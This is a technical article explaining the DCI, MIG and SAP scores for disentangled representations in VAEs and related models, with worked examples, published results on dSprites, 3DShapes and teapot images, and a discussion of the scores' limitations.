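# The DCI, MIG and SAP disentanglement metrics, and what they cannot show about a learned representation

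## Factors, codes and the table that relates them

Disentangled representation learning tries to build machine learning models whose internal variables correspond one to one with properties a person would recognise in the data, such as an object's colour or position in a picture. Three scores introduced in 2017 and 2018 measure how close a trained model comes to this. Abhishek Kumar, Prasanna Sattigeri and Avinash Balakrishnan introduced the Separated Attribute Predictability score (SAP). Ricky Chen and colleagues introduced the Mutual Information Gap (MIG), and Cian Eastwood and Christopher Williams introduced DCI, which stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. Each score compares an image's factors with its code. The factors, written z_1 to z_K, are numbers that describe the properties that generated the image. The code is the vector that the model computes from the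 image, with dimensions c_1 to c_L.

### Encoders, decoders and beta-VAE

An encoder is a neural network that turns an input, here usually a small image, into a code. A decoder turns a code back into an image. A variational autoencoder (VAE) trains the two together. Its encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each code dimension, and its decoder rebuilds the image from a random sample of the distribution they define. Training balances the reconstruction error against a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the distribution for each image moves away from a standard Gaussian with independent dimensions. To score the model, researchers usually use the mean as the code instead of a random sample, as Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) do in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*.

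Beta-VAE (Higgins et al., 2017) is the same model with the penalty multiplied by a number β greater than 1. Kim and Mnih (2018) explain why this might help in *Disentangling by Factorising*. Averaged over a dataset, the penalty is the sum of the information that the code carries about the image and the distance between the overall distribution of codes and the Gaussian. Reducing the distance pushes the code dimensions towards independence, but reducing the information makes reconstructions worse, and at a high enough β the code no longer holds enough information to recover the factors. Their own model, FactorVAE, keeps the ordinary VAE penalty and adds a separate one on dependence between the code dimensions.

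### Data with known factors

Most of this work uses synthetic images. The standard set, dSprites, shows white shapes on a black background. *dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) lists six factors, but colour has only one value, so five vary: shape (3 values), scale (6), orientation (40), and horizontal and vertical position (32 each). Every combination occurs exactly once, which gives 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 images and makes the factors independent by construction. 3DShapes shows a coloured object in a coloured room. *Disentanglement in Difference* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives its six factors as floor colour, wall colour and object colour (10 values each), size (8), shape (4) and angle (15), for a total of 480,000 images.

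The metrics need data with known factor values because they compare codes with those factors. A theorem by Locatello and colleagues gives a more fundamental reason for using such data. For independent factors, there are infinitely many alternative sets of variables that mix every factor with every other and still produce the same distribution of images. Images alone therefore give an algorithm no basis for selecting the original set over a mixed one, unless the algorithm's design or the data happens to favour it. The same researchers then trained more than 14,000 models on eight datasets and found no reliable way to identify the well-disentangled ones without labels.

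The theorem does not apply under some extra assumptions. In *DSReg*, Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026) prove that a method without labels can recover individual factors if, among other conditions, no two factors affect exactly the same set of observed variables. Zheng and colleagues still need the true factors to check that the recovery worked.

### Judging by eye, and the first scores

Researchers first assessed codes by eye. They would encode an image, vary one code dimension over a range of values while holding the others fixed, and decode each step. These decoded images form a latent traversal. If only size changes across them, that dimension seems to stand for size. Higgins et al. suggested "heuristic visual inspection" as one way to choose β when no labels are available.

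Kim and Mnih accept that traversals can reveal an outright failure but think they are unsuitable for comparing algorithms. For a fair comparison, a person would have to judge traversals from many starting images, for many random seeds and at many points in training. That takes too long, and two people may disagree. *Early Visual Concept Learning* (2016) had already included a protocol for comparing models quantitatively.

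The first widely used scores test how well a classifier can identify which factor was held fixed. For the beta-VAE score, one picks a factor, such as size, and generates pairs of images that share the same size while the other factors vary at random. One encodes both images of each pair, takes the absolute difference in every code dimension, and averages over the pairs. A dimension that stores only size will show a difference near zero. A linear classifier then predicts the fixed factor from these averages, and its accuracy is the score.

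Kim and Mnih found a flaw in this metric. They trained a beta-VAE on dSprites that stored horizontal position, vertical position and scale in three dimensions and ignored orientation. With shape left out of the test, the model scored 100%. When orientation was the fixed factor, none of the three differences was near zero, so the classifier could identify orientation from that pattern.

Their replacement, the FactorVAE score, fixes this flaw by giving the classifier less information. The test again fixes a factor and encodes a batch of images, then divides each code dimension by its usual spread over the whole dataset and records which dimension varies least. The classifier receives only the index of that dimension and predicts the factor that most often accompanied it in training. A factor that the code ignores has no dimension of its own, so the index cannot identify it.

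*Measuring Disentanglement* (Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues, 2020) classes both scores as "intervention-based". This label can mislead because the intervention is on the picture, not on the encoder or the code. For example, an experimenter holds the sprite's size constant and lets the other factors vary.

### The factor–code matrix

DCI, MIG and SAP are each computed from a table that relates codes to factors. To build the table, one encodes a sample of images, typically about 10,000, and records each image's code beside its factor values. The table has L rows, one for each code dimension, and K columns, one for each factor. The entry in row i and column j measures how strongly code dimension c_i relates to factor z_j. A fixed rule then reduces the table to one number. L and K need not be equal. The models of Locatello and colleagues all have ten code dimensions, and dSprites has five factors,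 so their table for dSprites is ten by five.

How strongly a code dimension relates to a factor can be measured in several ways. One is mutual information, the drop in uncertainty about the factor z once the code dimension c is known: I(c; z) = H(z) − H(z | c). Here H(z) = −Σ p log₂ p is the factor's entropy, the average uncertainty about its value. For example, a toy factor might take the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 equally often, which gives it an entropy of 2 bits. If the code dimension is low for 0 and 1 and high for 2 and 3, knowing it leaves two equally likely values, or 1 bit of uncertainty. The mutual information is therefore 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

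R-squared (R²) is the share of a factor's variance that a prediction accounts for. It equals one minus the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared deviations from the mean. The best prediction from the same low-or-high dimension is 0.5 for the low pair and 2.5 for the high pair. The squared errors add up to 1 and the squared deviations from the mean add up to 5, so R² is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. The same relation therefore scores half the maximum on mutual information and four fifths on R². The gap is wider if the dimension separates the outer values, 0 and 3, from the inner ones. The mutual information is still 1 bit, but the best prediction is 1.5 for both pairs, so R² is 0.

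### Four ways a code can hold its factors

Factors and code dimensions can be related in four ways. The table below shows each way for two independent factors of equal variance. Each entry is the R² of a straight-line prediction of one factor from one code dimension.

| Factors to code dimensions | Example | Entries for z_1 and z_2 |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | c_1 = z_1; c_2 = z_2 | c_1: 1, 0; c_2: 0, 1 |
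| One-to-many | c_1 = z_1; c_2 = z_1; c_3 = z_2 | c_1: 1, 0; c_2: 1, 0; c_3: 0, 1 |
| Many-to-one | c_1 = z_1 + z_2; c_2 = noise | c_1: 0.5, 0.5; c_2: 0, 0 |
| Many-to-many | c_1 = z_1 + z_2; c_2 = z_1 − z_2 | c_1: 0.5, 0.5; c_2: 0.5, 0.5 |

In the textbook ideal, each factor matches one code dimension and each dimension matches one factor, but there is often a good reason to encode a factor in several dimensions. Carbonneau and colleagues give the example of an angle. If it is stored as a single number from 0 to 2π, it jumps where the circle closes, while its sine and cosine, stored in two dimensions, change smoothly all the way round.

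Many-to-one is harder to defend if someone wants to use the dimensions separately. Zheng and colleagues imagine a household robot that has to slide a cup to the left without disturbing a knife beside it. If one dimension mixes the two positions, a correction meant for the cup can move the knife too. The many-to-many code in the last line has this problem in both dimensions, even though it loses no information, because adding and subtracting c_1 and c_2 recovers both factors exactly.

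Researchers disagree about which of these to call "disentangled". *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) traces the disagreement to the original definition, which required only that each code dimension represent a single factor and so seems to allow one-to-many codes. DCI is an exception to the paper's claim that all the commonly used scores nevertheless assume the stricter one-to-one version, because it reports the two requirements separately. Disentanglement in the narrow sense, also called modularity, means that a code dimension represents one factor, so its row has a single large entry. Completeness, also called compactness, means that a factor is represented in one dimension, so its column has a single large entry.

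### From a table to a number

The scores differ both in how they fill the table and in how they reduce it. MIG fills it with mutual information, SAP uses how well a single code dimension predicts the factor by itself, and DCI uses the weight that a predictor trained on the whole code gives to each dimension. To reduce the table, MIG and SAP take the gap between the two largest entries in each column and average over factors, while DCI measures how concentrated the rows and columns are. The informativeness part of DCI doesn't use the table; it is the predictor's accuracy or error. Because the two steps are separable, Locatello and colleagues paired every kind of table with every reducing rule to see which step causes the scores to differ.

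Any such reduction loses information. For the four small tables above, the gap rule gives the one-to-one code 1 and the many-to-many code 0, as one would hope, but it gives both of the other codes 0.5. A score of 0.5 therefore doesn't show whether the code copied one factor into two dimensions or merged two factors into one dimension.

### The scores in recent papers

Machine learning researchers usually evaluate a representation more simply. They train a probe, a separate small predictor, to recover some property from the code, and report how well it does. Plachouras, Guinot and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks*, argue that this method dominates the field and reveals little about how a code is organised. Researchers who do study that organisation still commonly use DCI, MIG and SAP. Zhang and colleagues report all three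 together for dSprites and 3DShapes. Jain, Varshney and colleagues (2026) do the same for dSprites in *DECAFS*, and Essalih, Khoufache and colleagues (2026) do so for 3DShapes in *Integrating Latent Block Models into Variational Autoencoders for Disentangled Representation Learning*.

All three papers include beta-VAE as a baseline, so their figures for it can be set next to each other.

| Beta-VAE as reported by | Data | MIG | DCI | SAP |
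|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | dSprites | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| Jain and colleagues | dSprites | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3DShapes | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Essalih and colleagues | 3DShapes | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

On dSprites, the MIG and DCI scores are nearly the same across papers, but the SAP scores differ more than fivefold. On 3DShapes, the main differences are in MIG and DCI, and they go in opposite directions. Some of this variation must come from training, since Zhang and colleagues set β to 4, Essalih and colleagues set it to 6, and Jain and colleagues copied their baselines from older work. Some probably comes from scoring, since Zhang and colleagues describe a DCI built from linear classifiers on individual code dimensions, which is not the procedure that Eastwood and Williams defined. These differences make a score from one paper a poor basis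 for judging a score from another.

The scores can also rank models differently within a single paper. Essalih and colleagues designed their model to give each factor a group of code dimensions. It has the highest mean DCI disentanglement in their comparison, 0.90, but its MIG of 0.45 is below the 0.62 of a beta-VAE with an extra regulariser. They attribute this to the one-to-many design, which MIG penalises and DCI disentanglement does not. The explanation is sound, but neither ranking is secure, because each model has ten seeds and the standard deviations of these scores and those of the nearest rivals are 0.08 to 0.18. Jain and colleagues report that their own model has a perfect DCI of 1.00 on dSprites and a MIG of 0.78, but the lowest SAP in their table, 0.50. The perfect score is less surprising because their generator receives the factor labels as input.

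The scores are also used on data other than toy images. In *LatentVerse*, Alafrange, Friedman and colleagues (2026) built a general tool for inspecting representations that reports DCI, MIG and SAP together. They tried it on codes computed from heart recordings and heart scans in UK Biobank, a large British medical database. These data have no known list of generating factors, so a clinical measurement serves as a factor instead. The codes from the recordings concentrated the signal for the PQ interval, a timing that doctors read off an electrocardiogram, in fewer dimensions than the codes from the scans did.

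Some papers don't report all three metrics. *From Core to Detail* (2026) reports MIG, DCI and the older FactorVAE score but not SAP, while *Disentanglement with Holographic Reduced Representations* (2026) pairs DCI with a newer family of scores called InfoMEC.

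## The DCI framework: disentanglement, completeness and informativeness

DCI measures how far a code is from an ideal one. Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, describe the ideal as a copy of the factors in which only the order and scale of the entries may differ. If the code has more dimensions than the K factors, K dimensions should form this copy and the rest should be "dead", carrying no information about any factor. A real code may mix factors in one dimension, spread a factor over several dimensions, or lack information about a factor, and DCI scores each of these faults separately.

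### From codes to an importance matrix

A researcher first trains the model on images whose factors are known, then runs the images through the encoder and keeps the codes. Next, the researcher fits K probes, one per factor, each of which predicts its factor from the whole code. Finally, the researcher measures how heavily each probe relies on each code dimension and how large its errors are.

The reliance figures form the factor–code matrix R, where R_ij is the relative importance of code variable c_i in predicting factor z_j. Any probe that provides these importances can be used, and Eastwood and Williams used two kinds.

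The first is lasso, a linear regression with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of its weights. The penalty pushes the weights of unhelpful inputs to exactly zero. One first rescales all codes and factors to mean zero and variance one so that the weights are comparable. R_ij is then the absolute value of the weight on c_i in the probe for z_j.

The second is a random forest, which here averages the predictions of ten decision trees. Each tree predicts z_j through a series of threshold tests, such as whether c_3 is above 0.5. R_ij is the share of tests in the forest for z_j that involve c_i. A forest can fit curved relations that a linear probe misses.

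These importances depend on what else the code contains, unlike measures that consider each code dimension separately. Suppose c_1 = z_1 + z_2 and c_2 = z_2, where the factors are independent and have equal variance. A linear probe for z_2 needs only c_2. A linear probe for z_1 must subtract c_2 from c_1, so it uses both, although c_2 alone carries no information about z_1. After rescaling, and with a negligible penalty, the rows of R are (1.41, 0) for c_1 and (1, 1) for c_2. These rows suggest that c_2 mixes the factors and c_1 encodes only one, which is the reverse of how the code was constructed. R describes how to recover the factors from the code, which can differ from how the factors produced the code.

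### The three scores

The disentanglement score starts from the rows of R. One divides each entry by its row total, so that the row adds up to 1, and computes the entropy of the result as if the entries were probabilities:

P_ij = R_ij / Σ_k R_ik

D_i = 1 + Σ_j P_ij log_K P_ij

The sum in the second line is the entropy with its sign reversed, so D_i is one minus the entropy. Logarithms to base K make the largest possible entropy equal to 1. D_i is 1 if c_i matters for a single factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall score weights each row by its share of the total importance in the matrix:

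D = Σ_i ρ_i D_i, where ρ_i = Σ_j R_ij / Σ_i Σ_j R_ij

Completeness applies the same calculation to the columns. One divides each entry by its column total and uses logarithms to base L, because a factor can spread over at most L dimensions:

Q_ij = R_ij / Σ_k R_kj

C_j = 1 + Σ_i Q_ij log_L Q_ij

C_j is 1 if only one dimension contributes to predicting z_j, and 0 if all L dimensions contribute equally. The overall C is the unweighted average of C_j over the factors.

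Informativeness is the prediction error of the probes, averaged over factors. Eastwood and Williams use the root-mean-square error on test images. They scale every factor to a standard deviation of 1, so an error of 1 is no better than always guessing the mean. A good code therefore has D and C near 1 and an informativeness near 0. In *DCI-ES*, Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022) subtract the error from 1, which makes higher scores better, so a reader has to check which version a paper uses.

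### A matrix worked by hand

Take two factors and three code dimensions with the importances below.

| | z_1 | z_2 | Row total | Weight ρ_i | D_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c_1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 1 |
| c_2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| c_3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 1 |

The first and third dimensions each matter for only one factor, so their scores are 1. The second splits its importance two to one between two factors. The entropy of (2/3, 1/3) is 0.92 bits, so its D_i is 1 − 0.92 = 0.08. The weighted sum is 0.40 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.08 + 0.45 × 1, so D is about 0.86.

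Completeness uses the columns. The first column, (0.8, 0.2, 0), has a base-3 entropy of 0.46, so C_1 is 0.54. The second, (0, 0.1, 0.9), has an entropy of 0.30, so C_2 is 0.70. Their average, C, is about 0.62.

A plain average of the three D_i would be 0.69. The weighted score is higher because the mixed dimension has only 15% of the total importance. The weights are mainly for handling dead dimensions. A probe often gives a dead dimension small accidental importances for several factors. A plain average would count it as a badly mixed dimension, but with its tiny weight it barely affects D.

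Unused dimensions can raise completeness, but they don't affect disentanglement. If one adds a fourth dimension that no probe uses, D stays at 0.86, but C rises from 0.62 to 0.70 because its logarithms now have base 4. The useful part of the code is the same in both cases.

D_i depends on the number of factors in a similar way. A dimension that gives 80% of its importance to one factor and 20% to another scores 0.28 when there are two factors and 0.79 when there are eleven. Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019), in *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, consider a dimension that gives 80% to one of eleven factors and 2% to each of the other ten, which scores 0.60. They count this as a failure of the metric, since the dimension plainly captures one factor. The entropy lowers the score more when the remaining 20% is spread over ten factors than when it all goes to one. That would suit someone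 who wants each dimension to affect as few other factors as possible, but it makes a score of 0.60 hard to interpret without the importance matrix.

Their second counterexample concerns the weights. The rows of the matrix are (1, 0) and (0.01, 0.09), so the first dimension captures z_1 fully and almost nothing captures z_2. D is still 0.957, because the first row has over 90% of the importance. This is a good reason not to report D alone, but informativeness would reveal the problem. If the entries were lasso weights on uncorrelated dimensions, the error for z_2 would be above 0.99, practically the same as guessing.

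Published versions of DCI differ in small ways that affect such cases. Eastwood and Williams use the raw lasso weights, so a factor that the probe barely predicts has small entries and little influence on D. Eastwood and colleagues and *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (2026) both require every column of R to add up to 1, which gives all factors equal influence however poorly the code captures them. The second counterexample still holds under this requirement, though its D becomes 0.960. *LatentVerse* describes weighting completeness by each factor's total informativeness as the standard method, but the 2018 results use the plain average.

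Eastwood and colleagues prove that if L = K and both D and C are 1, each row and each column of R has exactly one non-zero entry. If a linear probe also predicts the factors without error, each code dimension equals one factor up to sign and scale. For a smooth, invertible non-linear probe, each dimension is an invertible function of one factor, provided that R_ij is zero only when the probe for z_j ignores c_i. There is no comparable guarantee for scores below 1.

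### The teapot experiment

To test the scores, Eastwood and Williams rendered 200,000 colour images of a teapot, each 64 by 64 pixels. They sampled five factors independently and uniformly: azimuth (the camera's horizontal angle around the pot, over a full circle), elevation (from level to directly overhead), and the amounts of red, green and blue. They held shape and lighting constant and left out the background.

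They compared four models, each with ten code dimensions. The first was principal components analysis (PCA), a linear method that finds the directions along which the images vary most. The second and third were an ordinary VAE and a beta-VAE with β = 6. The fourth, InfoGAN, trains a generator to turn codes into images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones, while an auxiliary network learns to recover the code from the generated image. The auxiliary network served as the encoder. The three neural models had matching architectures. The researchers set β, and a similar coefficient for InfoGAN, by weighing image quality against how disentangled the traversals looked, so the choice of models still depended partly on visual judgement.

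The table below gives the results, with informativeness as an error.

| Model | D, lasso | C, lasso | Error, lasso | D, forest | C, forest | Error, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| VAE | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| Beta-VAE | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| InfoGAN | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.13 |

PCA is worst on every measure with both probes, but many of the other results depend on the probe. The VAE's disentanglement score is 0.67 with lasso and 0.86 with the forest, although its codes are the same. That difference is more than twice the gap between the VAE and InfoGAN with lasso. InfoGAN has the lowest error with lasso, but both VAEs have lower errors than InfoGAN with the forest.

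The order of the VAE and the beta-VAE on D also depends on the regressor. The VAE scores 0.01 higher with lasso and 0.04 lower with the forest. Eastwood and Williams call the two models' scores very similar and don't report how much they vary across training runs, so neither order is good evidence that one model is more disentangled than the other. In this experiment, multiplying the penalty by six made little difference to D.

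The scores for individual dimensions show how much the row weights matter. Under lasso, one of PCA's ten dimensions has a perfect D_i of 1.00, but the model's weighted total is 0.29. With the forest, a plain average of the ten D_i would put InfoGAN last among the neural models, at 0.84 against 0.85 for the VAE and 0.87 for the beta-VAE, but the weighted average puts it first. InfoGAN has three nearly dead dimensions, and the forest spread their small importance over several factors, so they have low D_i but count for little in the weighted average.

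Eastwood and Williams found that in traversals of all three neural models, changing one dimension seemed to produce a single kind of change in the image, which a viewer would probably have taken as success. But the traversals also showed three separate dimensions changing the azimuth in each model. Completeness measures this redundancy.

Eastwood and Williams also tested unfamiliar combinations of factors, as an extra outside the framework. They removed 21,238 images of reddish teapots seen from above before training, then used the probes to predict the factors of those images. With the forest, the average error rose from 0.09 to 0.15 for the VAE and from 0.10 to 0.16 for the beta-VAE. For InfoGAN it rose from 0.13 to 0.31, and the error for red alone rose from 0.14 to 0.63. InfoGAN, which had the highest disentanglement and completeness, was thus the least reliable of the three neural models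 on new combinations. One experiment isn't conclusive, but this one doesn't support the idea that a high D ensures this kind of generalisation.

Like the beta-VAE scores compared earlier, absolute DCI scores are hard to compare between papers. In *Unsupervised Disentanglement with Tensor Product Representations on the Torus*, Rotman, Dekel and colleagues (2022) trained models on teapot images with the same five factors as the 2018 paper, computed DCI with lasso and averaged over five seeds. Their ten-dimensional beta-VAE had a D of 0.19 and a C of 0.17, compared with 0.66 and 0.59 in 2018. They multiply D by a correction that lowers it when the importance matrix has too few independent rows to cover all the factors. C has no such correction and fell by a similar proportion, so most of the difference probably comes from training. Their new model scored 0.66 and 0.59, well above their baseline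 but the same as the 2018 beta-VAE.

### Known factors and the capacity of the probe

Eastwood and Williams describe several limits of the framework, the most basic being that it requires known factors. The list of factors also has to suit the purpose. Sepliarskaia and colleagues give the example of rectangles, which one can describe equally well by length and width or by diagonal and width. A code that stores the diagonal in one dimension and the width in another matches the second list perfectly but would score lower against the first.

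Another limit is that informativeness depends on the capacity of the probe, meaning how complicated a relation it can fit. For azimuth in the beta-VAE, the error with lasso is 0.80, so the probe accounts for about 36% of the variance. With the forest the error is 0.18, which corresponds to about 97%. The code contained information about azimuth in a form that a linear probe could not recover.

With a linear probe, informativeness therefore partly measures how simply the code stores the factors, which overlaps with disentanglement. Eastwood and Williams say that the overlap would disappear with a probe of unlimited capacity, and they consider the forest's error the better measure of informativeness. Even with a linear probe the overlap is only partial, since the probe recovers both factors perfectly from the earlier many-to-many code, c_1 = z_1 + z_2 and c_2 = z_1 − z_2, although that code's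 D and C are 0. Eastwood and colleagues later added a separate score, explicitness, for ease of recovery.

### Rotated factors

The data can also make disentanglement and completeness meaningless. Suppose the images depend on a linear combination of factors whose joint distribution is spherically symmetric, as with independent Gaussians of equal variance. Rotating the factors then gives a new set of variables with the same distribution, and the images fit either set equally well. No method that uses only the images can find the original axes, except by luck.

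The scores are very sensitive to that luck. If a code equals two such factors after a rotation by an angle θ, an unpenalised linear probe for either factor puts weights of cos θ and sin θ on the two dimensions. D and C are both 1 at 0 degrees, 0.39 at 10 degrees and 0 at 45 degrees, while the prediction error is zero at every angle. Eastwood and Williams therefore say that informativeness remains valid in such a case but the other two scores don't.

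A low score is defensible here because a rotated code does mix the factors, but the learning method is not at fault, since it had no way of doing better. Eastwood and Williams considered using the true factors to rotate the code into the best alignment before scoring it. They decided against this because they wanted to evaluate models that won't have access to the true factors when in use.

Their caveat covers linear mixing, where the problem disappears if at most one factor is Gaussian. The theorem of Locatello and colleagues extends the problem to non-linear models. *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021) points out that the theorem also applies to distributions that rotation does change, such as uniform ones. The teapot factors are uniform, so they avoid the problem under linear mixing but not in the general case. A high D on the teapots must therefore depend partly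 on how well the model's design suits the data.

### Circular factors

Azimuth is hard to capture for a different reason. An angle stored as a single number jumps where the circle closes, and the usual VAE penalty favours a Gaussian on a line, whose ends don't meet. Eastwood and Williams therefore say that models with such generic assumptions can't be expected to capture a circular factor accurately in one dimension. InfoGAN spread azimuth over three dimensions, two of which resembled a sine and a cosine of the angle, and the third a step function.

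Encoding a factor as a sine and a cosine needn't reduce disentanglement, because each dimension still serves only one factor. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) built such codes by hand and found that D stayed near 1 with a non-linear probe. Completeness does fall. If two of ten dimensions share a factor equally, C_j is 1 − log₁₀ 2, or 0.70, and if three share it equally, C_j is 0.52. So 0.70 is a fairer target than 1 for azimuth in the teapot experiment. With the forest, azimuth was the least complete factor for all four models, scoring 0.28 to 0.59, while the three colours scored 0.90 to 0.97 in the neural models. The shape of the factor explains some of the missing completeness, but at scores as low as 0.28 the models must also have used more dimensions than they needed.

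One possible remedy is to make every code dimension an angle on a circle, as Rotman and colleagues did in a VAE, so that one dimension can represent a full rotation without a jump. Their scores improved overall, but in the version with six circles azimuth was still less complete than the other factors. The lasso probe may be partly responsible. If the code's zero angle differs from the true one, the relation between the two angles has a break that a straight line can't fit.

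Giving the rotation a group of dimensions to itself doesn't always work either. Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Deny (2021), in *Addressing the Topological Defects of Disentanglement via Distributed Operators*, prove that no continuous encoder can do this for all possible images, because some images are symmetric. An equilateral triangle, for example, looks the same after a turn of 120 degrees. If one corner has a barely visible mark, the pictures before and after the turn are almost identical, yet the encoder would have to give them clearly different codes. A neural network that computes a continuous function can't keep those codes far apart as the mark gets fainter.

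Trained models showed a similar pattern. On rotated images of the handwritten digit 4, a VAE and two variants, one of them a beta-VAE, each had a single dimension that mostly encoded rotation. When the data included all ten digits, rotation affected many dimensions at once. A further analysis ruled out that rotation was confined to a small group of directions not aligned with the axes.

The proof concerns rotations in the plane of the image, so it doesn't apply directly to the azimuth of a solid object, and a teapot with a spout and a handle has little symmetry. The problem affects dSprites more, because a square looks the same after a quarter turn and an ellipse after a half turn. Identical images of these shapes can therefore have different orientation labels, which no encoder or probe can fully recover.

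## The Mutual Information Gap and the SAP score

Whereas DCI considers all the code dimensions together, MIG and SAP score each one separately against each factor. Both then take the gap between the two highest scores for each factor. MIG uses mutual information as the score, while SAP uses how well a straight line or a threshold on that one dimension predicts the factor.

### The formula for MIG

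Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, define the score as

MIG = (1/K) Σ_j [I(c_a; z_j) − I(c_b; z_j)] / H(z_j)

Here c_a is the code dimension that shares the most information with factor z_j, and c_b is the one that shares the second most. Both can differ from factor to factor.

Dividing by the entropy puts factors on the same scale regardless of how many values they have. A balanced binary factor has an entropy of 1 bit, while a position with 32 equally likely values has 5 bits, so position would otherwise dominate the average. If a factor has a finite number of values, its mutual information with a code dimension is between 0 and the factor's entropy, so MIG is between 0 and 1. An entry reaches its maximum when the code dimension determines the factor's value.

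Continuous factors have no such limit. Their entropy is differential entropy, which can be zero or negative. It is 0 bits for a factor distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, and −1 bit for one distributed uniformly between 0 and 0.5, so dividing by it makes no sense in either case. *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs* (2026) describes the division as potentially unstable for continuous variables and proposes a measure without it. For independent factors, that measure is the total mutual information under the best one-to-one pairing of code dimensions with factors. A more common remedy is to cut the factor's range into bins first. *metrics.py*, a Python file on GitHub that implements several disentanglement scores, uses 20 bins.

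### Why MIG subtracts the runner-up

A simpler score would average the largest normalised entry for each factor. Chen and colleagues gave two reasons for using the gap instead.

One reason is that the gap penalizes rotated codes, such as the many-to-many code from earlier, c_1 = z_1 + z_2 and c_2 = z_1 − z_2. If the two factors are independent, balanced and binary, each dimension takes its middle value half the time, which leaves each factor completely uncertain, and an extreme value the other half, which determines both. Each dimension therefore carries 0.5 bits about each factor. The simpler score would give this code 0.5, but its MIG is 0.

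MIG also subtracts the second-largest entry to penalize duplication. If c_1 and c_2 are both copies of z_1, the two largest entries for z_1 are both 1, so the gap is 0. Chen and colleagues argue that once one dimension models a factor reliably, the others need not carry information about it, which is a preference for completeness. The gap does not measure whether the top dimension for one factor also carries information about another.

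### The original estimator

Chen and colleagues treat the code as a random draw from the Gaussian that the encoder outputs for each image, so the encoder's uncertainty counts against the score. They compute mutual information from the side of the code, as the drop in uncertainty about c_i once one knows z_j, which gives the same number. In the notation used here, the estimate is

I(c_i; z_j) = H(c_i) + E[log Σ_n q(c_i | x_n) p(x_n | z_j)]

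where q(c_i | x_n) is the encoder's density for image x_n and the sum runs over every image that has the given factor value.

To compute the second term, one picks a factor value, draws an image with that value, and draws a code from the encoder's Gaussian for that image. One then averages the code's density over all images with the same factor value and takes the logarithm. The mean of these logarithms is the code's negative conditional entropy. Chen and colleagues use 10,000 draws for each factor value. For one value of scale in dSprites, each draw means averaging over 122,880 images. They estimate H(c_i) from draws over the whole dataset, and the full calculation takes a few minutes on the datasets they used.

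Sampling the codes removes the need for a special rule for unused dimensions. If a dimension's mean barely changes from image to image, the encoder's noise hides the change and the mutual information is close to 0.

But the noise also limits how high a good code can score. Suppose a dimension's codes have an overall variance of 1, as the VAE penalty encourages, and the encoder's noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The dimension can then carry at most log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. That is only two thirds of the 5 bits in a 32-valued position, even if the dimension encodes nothing else. As Chen and colleagues point out, a perfect score would require the noise to shrink to almost nothing, which would increase the VAE penalty. Locatello and colleagues later computed MIG from the encoder's mean instead, sorted into 20 bins, so their values measure something slightly different.

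### Tests on shapes and faces

Chen and colleagues used two synthetic datasets. On dSprites they scored scale, orientation and the two position coordinates, and treated shape as noise. On 3D Faces, a set of computer-generated heads, they scored the horizontal angle (21 values), the vertical angle (11) and the lighting (11), and treated the identity of the 50 faces as noise.

A comparison of MIG with the beta-VAE score used 200 beta-VAEs trained with different values of β and different starting points. The two scores mostly agreed on the best models, but MIG fell much faster among the rest. They disagreed most about a model that ranked above 75% of the others by the beta-VAE score but only 26% by MIG. Plots of that model's codes against the factors showed that only scale had its own dimension. The position factors were not aligned with single dimensions, and two dimensions encoded orientation.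 Traversing those two dimensions turned the shape in opposite directions.

This example supports MIG for anyone who wants one dimension per factor, which the beta-VAE score was not designed to check. It is weaker evidence that MIG is the better score overall, because Chen and colleagues picked their examples by looking for models with a high beta-VAE rank and a low MIG rank. That search can find models that the beta-VAE score ranks too high, but it would miss any that MIG ranks too high.

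They also plotted codes for models at different levels of MIG on dSprites, which helps interpret the scores. Models near 0.1 still did not align factors with single dimensions. Models near 0.3 looked much more disentangled, and at 0.4 the remaining faults were in orientation and, to a lesser degree, position. Near 0.5 the codes appeared aligned and disentangled. The best beta-VAE scored only 0.50.

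The symmetry of the dSprites shapes accounts for a small part of the shortfall from 1 to 0.5. If symmetric views count as identical, an image of an ellipse fits two orientations, a square four and a heart one. The average uncertainty about orientation is then 1 bit out of 5.3 (log₂ 40), so no encoder can raise the entry for orientation above about 0.81. With perfect entries for the other three factors, MIG could still reach 0.95, so most of the shortfall must come from encoder noise and imperfect separation.

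The paper used MIG mainly to compare learning methods. Chen and colleagues split the VAE penalty into three parts: the information the code carries about the image, the dependence between code dimensions, and the distance of each dimension from its target Gaussian. Their new model, beta-TCVAE, multiplies only the second part by β. It had the highest median MIG of the methods they compared, although many of its runs still scored poorly. Its best dSprites model scored 0.53, barely above the best beta-VAE, so its advantage was mainly that training succeeded more often. Averaged over 40 starting points per setting, lower dependence between dimensions was associated with higher MIG, more strongly for beta-TCVAE than for beta-VAE. These comparisons assume that MIG is a sound measure, so they don't test whether it is.

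### Alignment, tuning and generality

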